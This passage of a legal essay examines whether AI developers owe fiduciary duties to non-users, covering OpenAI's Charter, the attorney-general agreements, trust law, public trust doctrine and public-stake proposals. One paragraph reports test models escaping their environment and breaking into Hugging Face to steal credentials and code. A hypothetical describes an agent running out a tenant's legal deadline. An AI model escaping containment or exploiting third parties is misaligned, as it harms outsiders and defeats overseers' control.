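A trustee must avoid conflicts of interest or get permission for them, whereas OpenAI promises only to minimize them. The Charter's reference to a "primary" fiduciary duty also implies that OpenAI has others that rank lower, but the Charter does not identify them.

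The Charter's most concrete commitment is that OpenAI will stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years. People could argue about the odds, but a board would know what the promise required.

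OpenAI's fiduciary sentence added little to existing law in 2018, because a non-profit's directors already had to serve its purpose and had no investors to favour. Latsonas recounts that Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told an interviewer in 2017 that OpenAI wanted to be accountable only to humanity as a whole. OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019, and "our" in the sentence now covers a company in which Microsoft and other investors own most of the shares.

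In April, Altman (2026) set out five newer principles for OpenAI in *Our principles*, from democratization to adaptability, and left out the Charter's fiduciary sentence. In June, OpenAI (2026) said those five guide its work. The Charter was still on the company's website in September, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of OpenAI's restructuring.

### Whether the Charter binds anyone

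OpenAI's Charter gets its legal force mostly from agreements the company made in October 2025 with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had been reviewing its plan to restructure. Publishing a statement of principles on a website does not make it a contract with its readers. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company to publish the Charter, whose principles it will use to carry out its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

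Under the memorandum, the directors of the non-profit that controls the company owe fiduciary duties to the non-profit, its mission and its "public beneficiaries". When the company's directors decide safety and security issues, they must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. In Delaware the attorney general represents a non-profit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's as "all of humanity". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* had similarly urged treating the public as the beneficiary.

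Some people at OpenAI owe the public a duty that state officials can enforce, but it is narrower than the one stated in the Charter. If a new model threatened the jobs of a million translators, the company's directors could probably treat this as an economic question and balance it against investors' returns. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell which issues fall under it.

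A lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, might have tested the promise. He claimed that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust by becoming a for-profit business. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy replied that the money had come without conditions, so Musk had no charitable trust to enforce (Michigan Public, 2026). In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the claims. The jury did not rule on their merits (Fortune, 2026).

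### Why outsiders do not fit

Private fiduciary law has trouble covering non-users because its duties run from one party to another. Lange analyzes the relationship between the individual user and the developer, reasoning that a fiduciary owes duties to specific beneficiaries. Under the test for fiduciary status, the developer must also have undertaken to act for the beneficiary. The hospital has entrusted nothing to the developer, and the developer has not undertaken to act for it.

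Even if OpenAI's Charter, which is express and public, counts as the missing undertaking, the beneficiary must also reasonably rely on it, and a hospital administrator who has never read the Charter has not done so. A company also cannot promise to put each of eight billion people first. Lange borrows Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling's model of AI alignment, which has four parties (the AI system, the user, the developer and society), but applies fiduciary duties only between developer and user and takes no position on the other relationships.

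An agent that is loyal to its user can do real damage to someone else. Suppose a landlord uses an AI agent to raise a tenant's rent from $1,400 to $1,700 a month. Local law gives the tenant 30 days to challenge the increase before a tribunal, which would probably allow only $1,500. The agent can tell from her messages that she doesn't know about the deadline. It exchanges friendly messages with her about whether the landlord might accept a little less, then stops negotiating on day 31. She pays $200 a month more than the tribunal would probably have allowed, or $2,400 a year.

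The developer has breached no duty to the landlord. The agent pursued his goal, withheld no information from him and earned its developer no hidden commission. A human letting agent could have done the same, but the AI agent can do it for thousands of landlords at once. The tenant has no contract with the developer, and negligence law rarely compensates a stranger for a purely financial loss.

Outsiders can also be harmed when no user has asked for anything. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part, according to Not For Private Gain. They stole internal credentials and copied private code, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. A duty owed only to users, however strict, would not cover this kind of harm.

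### Impartiality between beneficiaries

Trust law has a rule for beneficiaries whose interests conflict. Suppose a man leaves $1 million in trust, with the income going to his widow for life and the rest to his children when she dies. Bonds at 5 per cent would pay her $50,000 a year and leave the children the original $1 million. Shares that pay 2 per cent and grow by 5 per cent a year would pay her only $20,000 in the first year, but would leave the children about $2.65 million if she lived another 20 years.

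The trustee's duty of impartiality requires her to give due regard to both the widow and the children, follow any priorities in the trust document, and not favour the children because she likes them better. If she splits the money equally between bonds and shares, the widow gets $35,000 in the first year and the children get about $1.83 million after 20 years. A court would very likely accept this, and would accept other splits too. The duty rules out bad reasons for a decision but allows a range of results.

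Some legal scholars apply the same duty to governments. The Independence Institute's *The Constitution was adopted amid a belief that government is a public trust* describes an article arguing that fiduciaries may not treat people differently without reasonable cause. The article defends the Supreme Court's 1954 decision against racial segregation in Washington, DC's schools on that basis, since skin colour is not a reasonable cause for treating pupils differently.

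If the tenant uses an assistant from the same developer, she and the landlord are both beneficiaries. The developer cannot make the landlord's agent work for her as well, but it can set rules for all its agents, such as a ban on prolonging a negotiation past a legal deadline that the other side does not know about. Each agent would then be loyal to its own user within rules that the developer had chosen impartially. Lawyers similarly argue for one client under rules of procedure that protect both sides.

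This helps the tenant only because she has an account. Impartiality governs how a trustee treats existing beneficiaries and does not make anyone a beneficiary. A legislature could extend the class of beneficiaries to anyone a developer's agent communicates with on a user's behalf. A court could identify these people from the agent's logs, and the tenant would be among them even if she had never used AI. The hospital would still be excluded before an attack, because no agent would have contacted it.

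Extending the class of beneficiaries to all of humanity would greatly weaken the duty. The widow's trustee has one fund to divide and a document that sets out who gets what. A developer deciding whether to release a model has neither, so it could find an impartial justification for almost any choice. The duty would still rule out a few reasons. For example, the developer could not use the fact that the hospital is not a customer as a reason to ignore it.

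### A purpose instead of a beneficiary

A drafter can avoid identifying beneficiaries by giving the fiduciary a purpose. A private trust normally needs definite beneficiaries, because otherwise nobody could hold the trustee to account. Charitable trusts are the main exception. Their trustees serve a purpose such as relieving poverty or promoting health, and the state attorney general polices them on the public's behalf. Many American states also allow non-charitable purpose trusts, with a person appointed to enforce them. Anthropic's trust, which elects most of the company's board, is a purpose trust.

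If a developer's directors owe their duty to a purpose, the duty applies as long as protecting people like the hospital's patients falls within that purpose. Nobody has to show that the hospital entrusted anything to the directors. But the hospital could not complain about its own treatment, so someone else would have to complain that the directors had neglected the purpose.

The purpose must also be clear enough for a judge to apply. In *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804), a woman had left her property to the bishop for whatever objects of "benevolence and liberality" he approved of. The English court refused to enforce the trust because those words covered more than charity and no judge could tell whether the bishop had kept to them. Her relatives got the property. Courts tolerate more vagueness in charitable purposes, so the mission of OpenAI's non-profit, which is charitable, would probably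 survive. But a valid purpose can still be too vague to guide a board deciding on a release.

A developer that controls the wording of its purpose can change what it owes. Fortune (2026) reported in February that OpenAI had changed the mission statement in its tax filings six times in nine years, and that the latest version had dropped every reference to safety. The memorandum with California makes this harder for the company, which needs the non-profit's written approval to amend its stated mission. The non-profit must notify the attorney general at least 21 days before consenting. This gives him time to object, but the memorandum does not give him a veto.

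A legislature or a founder could choose a much narrower purpose than benefiting humanity. For example, the purpose could be to prevent the release of any model that would help an untrained person break into a hospital's computers, until hospitals have had 90 days to prepare. Two competent boards might disagree about whether a particular model met that description, but both would know what to test for and when they had to wait. However, someone has to foresee the danger first, and open standards such as loyalty were supposed to remove that need. A few specific prohibitions, plus a general purpose to cover whatever they miss, may work best.

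OpenAI's rule on safety and security decisions leaves the purpose broad but forbids the company's directors to consider stockholders' returns. Not For Private Gain regards this as the most important concession the attorneys general won. Like impartiality, the rule excludes a reason for deciding, and a court can look for that reason in board papers without deciding what is good for humanity.

### Governments as fiduciaries

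Governments have power over people who never individually agreed to it, and some legal theorists explain the limits on that power in fiduciary terms. James Madison called the federal and state governments "different agents and trustees of the people". Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent have built a modern theory on the same idea. Their paper *Keeping the Promise of Public Fiduciary Theory* (2016) summarises the theory's test of legitimacy, that it must always be possible to interpret a state's actions as taken on behalf of everyone subject to its power.

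The state must give due regard to the interests of the people it affects and publicly justify its decisions, but it does not have to give everyone what they want. In most human rights cases, a court first asks whether the state has infringed a right. If it has, the state must show that the infringement was a proportionate way to achieve a public end. A few acts, such as torture and genocide, can never be justified. Criddle and Fox-Decent compare the bans on these acts to the strict rule against a trustee's conflicts of interest.

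The theory suits non-users in some ways. It does not require people to have entrusted anyone with power. International law regards an occupying army as a trustee of the people who live in the territory, though they did not choose it. A state can also breach its duty before anyone is harmed. In *Agiza v. Sweden* (2005), the United Nations Committee Against Torture held that deporting someone to face a serious risk of torture can break the law even if the torture never happens, because the wrong lies in recklessly disregarding the risk. By analogy, a developer that ignored its own test results would wrong the hospital on the day it released the model.

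In *A Fiduciary Theory of Judging* (2013), Ethan Leib, David Ponet and Michael Serota argued that judges are fiduciaries of the public too, because they have power over the public's legal interests. Eyal Benvenisti extended the idea to people in other countries in *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013). A country that dams a river, for example, may ruin farmers downstream in another country, who have no vote in the decision. Benvenisti argued that a government should take account of foreigners in this position, hear them and give them reasons for its decisions, though it may still put its own citizens first.

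Benvenisti's version is probably the best model for developers. Non-users are in much the same position as the farmers, and a developer could hear their concerns and give them reasons for its decisions while still owing a stronger duty to users.

### Davis's objection and the replies

The main objection to these theories is that public officials are too unlike trustees. Davis pointed out in *The false promise of fiduciary government* (2014) that officials do not serve a discrete class of beneficiaries and have no single thing to maximise. He also denied that the framers of the Constitution or Congress intended judges to hold officials to fiduciary standards.

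Davis then looked at how such duties had worked in court and found that even the few narrow ones Congress had imposed, aimed at corruption and self-dealing, caused problems. The honest services statute, for example, makes it a crime to deprive the public of an official's honest services, but in 2010 the Supreme Court limited it to bribes and kickbacks because a wider reading would have been too vague. According to Davis, broader duties did worse because they either restate the existing problems of public law in new words or impose constraints that make government unworkable.

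One reply from supporters is historical. Leib's *Fiduciary Law and the Law of Public Office* (2021) traces the two bodies of law to a shared development in seventeenth-century England, which weakens the complaint that public lawyers are borrowing a concept from another field. But a shared history does not show that judges can apply the concept to a modern agency.

Part of Criddle and Fox-Decent's reply to other critics also counts against Davis. Many private fiduciaries have nothing simple to maximise either, and the trustees of a charity carry out a mandate without catering to each beneficiary's particular wishes. International courts, which have issued more than 37,000 judgments, usually examine a state's reasons and leave it some room for judgement, rather than asking whether it reached the best result.

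Davis could answer that this is ordinary judicial review under another name. He may be right about governments, since American courts already require agencies to give reasons. The objection is much weaker for AI developers, because no general body of law obliges a private company to consider outsiders' interests and explain itself to them. Restating the principles of public law as a duty on developers would therefore add to existing law.

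Criddle and Fox-Decent's critics, Leib and Galoob, think that fiduciary norms govern how people deliberate as well as how they behave. On their view, a fiduciary must care about the beneficiary for the right reasons and keep looking for new information about her interests. They conclude that the fiduciary model suits judges, may or may not suit agencies, and does not fit international law. Criddle and Fox-Decent reply that motives matter little in law. A trustee who profits from her position without permission is in breach even if she meant well, and one who does her job properly out of fear of a lawsuit is not. Criddle and Fox-Decent's version would be much easier to apply to developers, because a court can read a company's stated reasons but would struggle to establish whether its directors really cared about hospitals.

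A more general worry is that the fiduciary idea is too flexible. A 2020 post on the law blog Balkinization called its spread "fiduciary creep" and said its politics seemed to have shifted from right to left after Donald Trump's election. In *Against Fiduciary Constitutionalism*, Samuel Bray and Paul Miller objected that scholars had used it both to justify a 1954 school desegregation decision and to argue about how far Congress may delegate its powers. They called the result "bad fiduciary law and bad constitutional law". A company could exploit the same flexibility, which is a good reason to spell out in the statute what the duty requires.

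### Whether a developer holds public power

These theories concern people who hold public power, which a private company probably does not. A government can bind people to rules they disagree with and use force against anyone who disobeys. A developer cannot tax the hospital or order it to do anything. Users have to accept the developer's rules, but they can stop using its products.

American courts have occasionally treated a private company as if it were a government. In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), the Supreme Court held that a shipbuilding company that owned a whole town had to respect free speech there. Courts have kept this exception narrow. In 2020 a federal appeals court refused to apply it to YouTube, although billions of people use the site. A frontier developer is more like YouTube than like the company town.

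The best argument for including developers starts from the values behind the theory. Criddle and Fox-Decent ground fiduciary duties, in both private and public law, partly in non-domination, the principle that nobody should be at the mercy of another's arbitrary power. The hospital is arguably at the developer's mercy, since a decision the developer makes in private could expose its systems to thousands of new attackers. But chemical companies have similar power over their neighbours and are not their fiduciaries, so a fiduciary duty must require more than the discretion to endanger others.

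A developer could take on public work. If a state used its model to decide claims for disability benefits, the developer would be helping to exercise the state's authority over the claimants, and the state could attach fiduciary duties to the contract. A developer could also grow powerful enough to resemble a government. If one company controlled systems that did most economically valuable work, people could no more avoid its decisions than a government's. Altman warned in April 2026 that a handful of companies might come to hold such power. He has also said that he expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year, according to Not For Private Gain. The fiduciary theory of government might fit such a developer fairly well, but by then the company would also be much harder to regulate.

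For now, a court is unlikely to find that a developer holds public power over people who do not use its products. A legislature can impose the duties without such a finding, as it does when it requires a factory to consult its neighbours. It can use the theory as a guide to what the duties should contain.

### Who decides what humanity's interest is

Suppose a developer has a model that reads X-rays as well as a specialist and is also very good at finding weaknesses in hospital software. If the developer releases it openly, a clinic with no radiologist can start diagnosing patients this year. A large hospital in another country has plenty of radiologists but old computers, so it would rather the developer waited. Both are part of humanity, and they might still disagree even with more information.

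The Charter has no procedure for settling such a disagreement, so in practice the company decides. In *Our principles*, Altman says that key decisions about AI should be made through democratic processes and not just by AI labs, but he does not say which ones. The attorneys general of California and Delaware have more legitimacy because voters elect them, but Delaware has about a million people, and the clinic's patients are probably not among them.

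Criddle (2010) argued in *Fiduciary Administration* that officials who represent the public should deliberate and act reasonably for its welfare, but need not follow its shifting opinions. Congress may sometimes serve the public better by giving unelected administrators, rather than the President, the final say on regulations. A developer might claim the same independence for its safety experts, but an agency gets its powers and goals from an elected legislature, while a developer's board has chosen its own.

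A legislature could therefore make the value judgments itself, such as how much extra risk to hospitals is acceptable, and leave the developer to apply them. If it cannot agree on a standard, it could instead impose a duty governing how the developer decides. Before releasing a model, the developer would have to identify the groups it is likely to affect, consult people who can speak for them, keep its own profits out of the safety decision and publish its reasons. In the X-ray example, the developer would have to hear from both the clinic and the hospital and warn the hospital in time for it to update its computers, but neither would have a right to the outcome it wanted.

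## Applying the public trust doctrine to AI

Under the public trust doctrine, American courts treat the state as trustee of certain resources, such as navigable waters and the land beneath them, for the benefit of the entire public. People do not have to be customers or to have entrusted anything to anyone to be beneficiaries. The doctrine is difficult to apply to AI developers because they are not the state.

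### How the doctrine works

A public trust has a resource, a trustee, a beneficiary and limits on what the trustee may do. The state is the trustee and the public is the beneficiary. Wood and Billick (2026), in *The Public Trust Doctrine as a Tool for Environmental Justice*, count future generations as part of the public. The state may let private businesses use the resource, but it cannot dispose of the resource as freely as it could an old office building.

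In *The Public Trust in Data*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2022) traces the public trust doctrine to Roman law, which treated the air, running water, the sea and its shores as common to all. In 1821 a New Jersey court relied on the doctrine when it refused to let a private claimant keep the public away from the oysters in a tidal river.

The leading American case is *Illinois Central Railroad v. Illinois* (1892). In 1869 the Illinois legislature gave the railroad more than a thousand acres of land under Lake Michigan, along the Chicago shore. Four years later it revoked the grant, and the railroad argued that this deprived it of its property. The Supreme Court ruled for the state. Justice Stephen Field wrote that a state could not "abdicate its trust over property in which the whole people are interested". The state could give up parts of the lakebed only if doing so served the public's interest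 in the water or did not substantially impair that interest in what remained.

The doctrine applied mostly to water until Joseph Sax, a law professor, published an article on it in 1970. Sax listed three restrictions that lawyers commonly associated with the trust: the state must keep the property available to the general public, may not sell it even at a fair price, and must preserve it for particular kinds of use. He thought the doctrine had no fixed content and judges used it to express "concerns about the insufficiencies of the democratic process". A few well-organised interests can get a grant through a legislature while the many people who each lose a little from it do not notice, and a court can make the legislature reconsider. Environmental lawyers took up the argument enthusiastically.

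Their best-known victory concerned Mono Lake in eastern California. Los Angeles had held state permits since 1940 to take water from the streams that feed the lake. The lake lost about a third of its surface, and coyotes could walk to an island where gulls nested. In *National Audubon Society v. Superior Court* (1983), the California Supreme Court held that the state had to consider the lake when it allocated water and protect it where feasible. The state also had a continuing duty to supervise the use of the water, so the city had no permanent right to take water in amounts that harmed the lake. The court did not stop the diversions and accepted that the state might sometimes have to allow harm because people need water. In 1994 the state's water board restricted the city's share to let the lake recover.

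A developer would find the Mono Lake rule more troublesome than the rule in *Illinois Central* because it lets the state reopen properly granted permits decades later.

### Attempts to extend it to the climate

Lawyers have argued that the atmosphere is a trust resource too, and that governments break the trust by permitting too much pollution. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court accepted in 2013 that the state's trust duties cover the air, but the state constitution expressly makes Pennsylvania a trustee of its natural resources.

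Federal courts have mostly dismissed these claims. In 2012 a judge in Washington, DC dismissed *Alec L. v. Jackson* because he thought the doctrine did not apply to the federal government. A federal judge in Oregon decided the opposite in *Juliana v. United States* in 2016. In 2020 an appeals court ordered the judge to dismiss that case without deciding whether the doctrine applied. It held that the young plaintiffs lacked standing because no court could order the national climate plan they wanted. The judge let them amend their complaint in 2023, but the appeals court ordered a final dismissal in 2024, and the Supreme Court declined to review it in 2025.

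BIICL's *Impairment of public trust resources*, a survey by a British legal institute, found one case that succeeded after a full trial, *Held v. Montana* (2023). Young Montanans overturned a law that barred state agencies from considering greenhouse gases when reviewing projects. Montana's Supreme Court upheld the result in 2024, relying on the right to a clean and healthful environment in the state's constitution. Ryan (2025) finds that such suits do best in states whose constitutions contain a public trust or an environmental right. Judges have been reluctant to extend the doctrine on their own, even to the air, which Roman law included. Legislators who want a public trust to cover some part of AI will probably have to write it into law.

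### What the trust property would be

Data the government already holds, such as hospital, court and weather records, fits the doctrine best because the government is the obvious trustee. Fahey and Fernandez (2026) propose legal and technical ways to give the public more control over this data.

Huq would go further and include personal data held by private companies. He proposes that states and cities declare themselves trustees of their residents' data, starting with location data from phones, apps and sensors. The companies would keep the data on their own computers, partly so that officials could not misuse it, but the public would be the beneficial owner. The trustee could charge companies a fee, forbid uses such as training facial recognition systems, or require companies to contribute to public projects such as tracking an epidemic. An attorney general or a private person could challenge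 the trustee's decisions in court. Some cities have taken steps in this direction. Barcelona, for example, requires a bike-sharing firm to hand over its location data to a public platform, where residents debate how to use it.

Huq argues that personal data resembles a fishery. Data on one person's movements is worth very little, but data on a million people's movements is valuable, so dividing it into individual property makes little sense. The Supreme Court also held in 1991 that nobody can copyright bare facts, which makes it harder for companies to object that the state is taking their property. Unlike fish, data is not depleted by use, but Huq thinks this does not matter much because courts have always adapted the rules to the resource.

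Human writing is a more ambitious candidate for a public trust resource. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, published in the New York Times, Senator Bernie Sanders argued that developers had built AI on a public resource "far more valuable than oil", humanity's accumulated knowledge and labour. The claim has some moral force but is weak as trust law, because the state has never held this resource. Living authors usually own the copyright in their books, and anyone may use a book whose copyright has expired. A developer that copies a novel may wrong the novelist, but everyone else can still read it.

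Radio spectrum is a closer parallel for AI infrastructure. The federal government licenses frequencies for limited periods, and a broadcaster has to serve the public interest to keep its licence. Developers need no such general licence to train a model, but they do need large amounts of land, water and electricity. *Who Gets the Grid?* (Durand, 2026) reports that data centres waiting to connect to Ontario's electricity grid could together add more than 10,000 megawatts of demand, in a province whose recent peak was about 25,000. Many of these projects may never connect, but a government choosing among them has considerable bargaining power.

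The doctrine is hardest to apply to the models themselves, even though they matter most for safety. Illinois held the lakebed before the railroad did, whereas a private company made the model. If a state declared the weights to be trust property, the company would argue that this was a taking, for which the Constitution requires compensation. The doctrine also exists to keep resources open to the public, and giving the public free access to a model that can break into computers would endanger the hospital in the earlier example.

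### Why the doctrine does not bind developers directly

A federal court has rejected a public trust claim against a frontier AI developer. In May 2025 Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer in Hawaii, sued OpenAI to keep its products out of the state until it adopted comprehensive safety measures, claiming among other things that it had violated the public trust. In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed that claim for good because Hawaii's constitution imposes the trust on "the State and its political subdivisions", and OpenAI is neither. Hunt answered that government offices in Hawaii use OpenAI's systems, but he had not sued any of them.

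The court also held that Hunt lacked standing, because the harms he described might never happen and would not affect him differently from other residents. It let him amend his other claims, including public nuisance and negligent design, and the parties were still disputing an injunction in October 2025, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025).

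A state can sue a private company that damages trust property. Hawaii is suing BP, Exxon Mobil, Shell and other oil companies for, among other things, harm to "public trust resources", as Inside Climate News' *Judge Dismisses Trump Administration’s Bid to Block Hawaii Climate Lawsuit* reports. In April 2026 a judge dismissed the federal government's case to stop the suit. The claim belongs to the state as trustee and covers only the trust property. If intruders used a developer's model to corrupt a state's water records, the state might have a similar claim if its law treated those records as trust property. Nobody could bring such a claim over an attack on a private hospital's computers, because they are not trust property.

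Huq's proposal reduces this mismatch for data. Once a legislature makes the public the beneficial owner of data on a company's servers, the trust's rules bind the company too. But those rules limit only what the company does with the data, so a developer could follow all of them and still release the model that threatens the hospital.

### What an agency would have to do

Most developers will encounter the doctrine when they ask a government for something. Suppose a developer asks a state for a 200-acre lakeshore site, three million gallons of lake water a day to cool a data centre there, 500 megawatts from the grid, and 20 years of records from the state's public hospitals.

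Whether a grant of public land is lawful depends partly on whether the land was ever under water. In Illinois, if the land was always dry, a court asks only whether the legislature clearly authorised the new use. If the site is old lakebed, the court asks whether the main purpose of the grant is to benefit a private interest. Courts in Hawaii, California, Idaho and North Dakota closely examine an agency's reasons and evidence. The agency should therefore record what the public gains and which other sites it considered. A lease is also safer than a sale.

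If the state follows California, the Mono Lake rule applies to the water. The agency must study the effect on the lake before it grants the permit, and it must avoid harm where it can. If the lake begins to shrink in the eighth year, the agency may cut the allowance from three million gallons to one million, even though the developer designed its cooling system around the larger figure.

Electricity is not a traditional trust resource, and utility regulators usually decide who connects to the grid under ordinary statutes. A legislature could declare grid capacity a trust resource. The regulator would then have to explain why connecting a data centre would not leave households short of power or paying for the new lines.

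The hospital records would also need a statute, and a definition of impairment. Copying the records does not use them up, but it could expose patients' identities, and an exclusive licence would shut out university researchers. An agency acting as trustee would probably remove identifying details, offer the same terms to anyone qualified and charge a fee. It might also ask for free use of any diagnostic tool the developer builds from the records. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in 2017 that trust duties also govern the money from oil and gas under state parks, so the agency might face limits on how it could spend the fee.

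An agency has to set conditions on data before transferring it to a developer, because it cannot later undo a model's training on the records the way it can reduce a water permit.

None of this protects hospitals from the developer's next model. The agency could add a clause to the lease requiring the developer to warn hospitals 90 days before it releases any model trained on the site that would help an untrained person break into hospital computers. The state could enforce this as a contract. But the doctrine protects only the lake and, if the legislature chooses, the records, so it does not require the agency to ask for the clause, and a developer that disliked the clause could build in another state.

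The courts have not agreed on whether the public trust doctrine binds the federal government, so a federal agency might not owe even the duty to protect the resource. The federal government controls much of what a frontier developer might want, including spectrum and federal datasets.

Kidd and Simmons (2025), in *Public Choice and Public Trust*, oppose extending the doctrine at all. They argue that the modern version lets politicians redistribute property under the pretence of public benefit, and that this encourages lobbying and discourages private conservation. Their worry applies to the hospital records, because developers would lobby any official who could choose which of them received the records. That is a good reason to publish the terms and offer them to everyone. Others object that judges should not overrule elected officials about public property. Huq replies that not every part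 of a democracy needs to answer to voters at every moment, and that few people would want politicians to have complete control over the police or elections.

### The state as a trustee of company shares

In 2026 the idea of a public resource reappeared in proposals for the government to hold shares in AI companies on the public's behalf. Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) in the Senate on 18 June. It would impose a one-time tax, payable in stock, on companies with more than $200 million in annual AI receipts. A company with 100 shares would issue 100 new ones to the government, which would then own half. The tax would apply to every class of shares, including those with extra votes, and companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI business within 90 days.

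The bill would place the shares in a fund managed by seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. They would vote the shares and put their own representatives on each company's board. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that a payout of 5 per cent a year would be worth more than $1,000 to everyone in America. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or just over $1,000 each for about 340 million people. The $7 trillion must include shares in many companies other than frontier developers, because Alphabet, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI are together worth about $7.7 trillion, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit*, and half of that is less than $4 trillion. The bill also covers data centres, chips and robots.

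Sanders drew on the work of two law professors, Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, whose *Sharing the Algorithm* proposed that generative AI companies pay a one-time tax in stock. They argue that an income tax collects nothing from a company that is still making losses and cannot reach a tax-exempt one, whereas any large company can easily issue shares. A settlement with Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, set a small precedent by giving the people who sued it a 23 per cent stake. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect companies to argue in court that the tax is an unconstitutional taking. Windfall Trust's *How Trump and Sanders would take AI stocks* explains that they prefer a public fund to giving each citizen shares, because scattered shareholders would have no influence. The fund could borrow against its shares but not trade them.

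In April 2026 OpenAI called for a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* that in July Sam Altman floated having leading AI companies give 5 per cent of their equity to American public funds. If the companies in Sanders's estimate gave up 5 per cent instead of 50, the payout would fall to about $100 a person.

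| | Sanders's bill | Bearer-Friend and Polcz | OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | 50 per cent, in newly issued shares | A fraction, in shares | Altman has separately suggested 5 per cent |
| Manager | Seven commissioners | A public fund with a board | A public fund |
| Influence on companies | Half the votes, and seats on boards | Limited governance powers | Presented as a financial stake |
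| Use of the money | Payments to residents, health care, education, housing | Public benefit, including displaced workers | Payments to citizens |
| Prospects | Unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress | Academic proposal, and a source for Sanders's bill | Company proposal |

The judgement about the bill's prospects comes from Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Sanders compares his fund to those of Norway and Alaska, which invest money from oil. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that those governments already owned or controlled the oil, as Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. Sanders's fund would be a trust once it existed, but the public trust doctrine is not the reason for creating it. His case rests more on compensating people for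 the use of their work, though a fund for all Americans would compensate a novelist no better than someone who had never written anything.

### A share of the profits and a duty of safe conduct

A public stake entitles people to money when AI companies do well. It is independent of a duty of safe conduct, which requires a company to take precautions even when they cost it money. Alaskans received their oil dividend in 1989, the year the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled millions of gallons of oil off their coast, but it took other laws to hold Exxon responsible for the damage. Similarly, paying $1,000 to each patient of a hospital whose computers had failed would not help the hospital, and patients of a hospital outside the United States would not even receive the payment.

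Sanders's bill does more than share profits, because it requires the commissioners to promote "public safety" and gives them votes to do so. With half the votes, they could normally block a proposal but not force one through. Their representatives on company boards must also advance public safety, and the bill protects them from lawsuits if doing so costs the company money. It expressly overrides the duty to balance interests in a public benefit corporation. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* criticises this clause because shareholders could no longer sue over what would usually be a breach of fiduciary duty. It is probably the bill's most useful clause for someone who wants directors to put safety first.

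But the bill also gives them four other goals, without ranking the five: worker welfare, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Suppose the board has to decide whether to release the model that endangers hospitals, and the company is running short of cash. One representative could vote to wait for public safety, another could vote to release the model to keep the company solvent, and both would have obeyed the bill. OpenAI's agreement with California is clearer, since it requires directors to disregard stockholders' returns when they decide safety issues. Sanders's bill also sets no safety standard for the companies themselves and gives the public no right to sue over one.

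A large public stake could make the government a worse regulator. If a three-month delay reduced a developer's value from $1 trillion to $980 billion, a fund with half the shares would lose $10 billion, and its annual payout would fall by $500 million. Few voters would notice a loss of about $1.50 each, but the officials who had planned to spend the money would. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor quoted by Blueprint for Free Speech, warns that a government with a stake in an AI company may hesitate to act against it on safety or competition. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that the companies may be seeking insurance against regulation.

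Bearer-Friend and Polcz think the danger of corruption is smaller if the government holds modest stakes across the industry, since it has no reason to favour one company. This helps with favouritism between companies, but a rule that slowed every developer would still reduce the value of every stake. They sensibly describe their tax as a tool to use alongside regulation. A legislature that wants both money and safety could give the fund non-voting shares, put the safety duty in a separate statute, and assign enforcement to an agency whose budget does not depend on the fund.

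## Fitting a duty to the public into corporate law

A developer's directors already owe fiduciary duties, whoever holds the shares, and a new duty to the public has to work alongside them. State law sets the existing duties, and Delaware's rules matter most because OpenAI and Anthropic, like most large American companies, are incorporated there.

### Duties to the company and its stockholders

The directors of an ordinary Delaware company owe loyalty and care to the company and its stockholders. Courts think of stockholders as residual claimants, who get whatever is left after the company has paid its workers, suppliers, lenders and taxes. Directors should try to increase that remainder over the long term. They may look after workers, customers or neighbours, but only as a way of doing so.

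The Delaware courts applied this principle to craigslist, a classified advertising website, in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster ran the site largely as a public service and charged for only a few kinds of advertisement. Together they owned 71.6 per cent of the shares, and eBay owned the rest. After eBay began to compete with craigslist, the two men adopted a poison pill, which makes it prohibitively expensive to build up a large block of shares. They argued that it would stop a future owner from abandoning craigslist's public-service mission after they died.

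Chancellor William Chandler cancelled the pill. He admired the two men's wish to serve communities, but they had chosen a for-profit company and accepted millions of dollars from eBay, so they had to promote the company's value for its stockholders. "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that," he wrote.

The ruling is narrower than that sentence. Chandler was reviewing a defensive measure aimed at another stockholder, and courts make directors prove that such a measure is reasonable. He did not order craigslist to charge for more advertisements. He also remarked that nobody could have objected if the two men had been the only stockholders affected. A private AI developer would be in that position as long as all its investors wanted safety to come first.

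### What the business judgment rule protects

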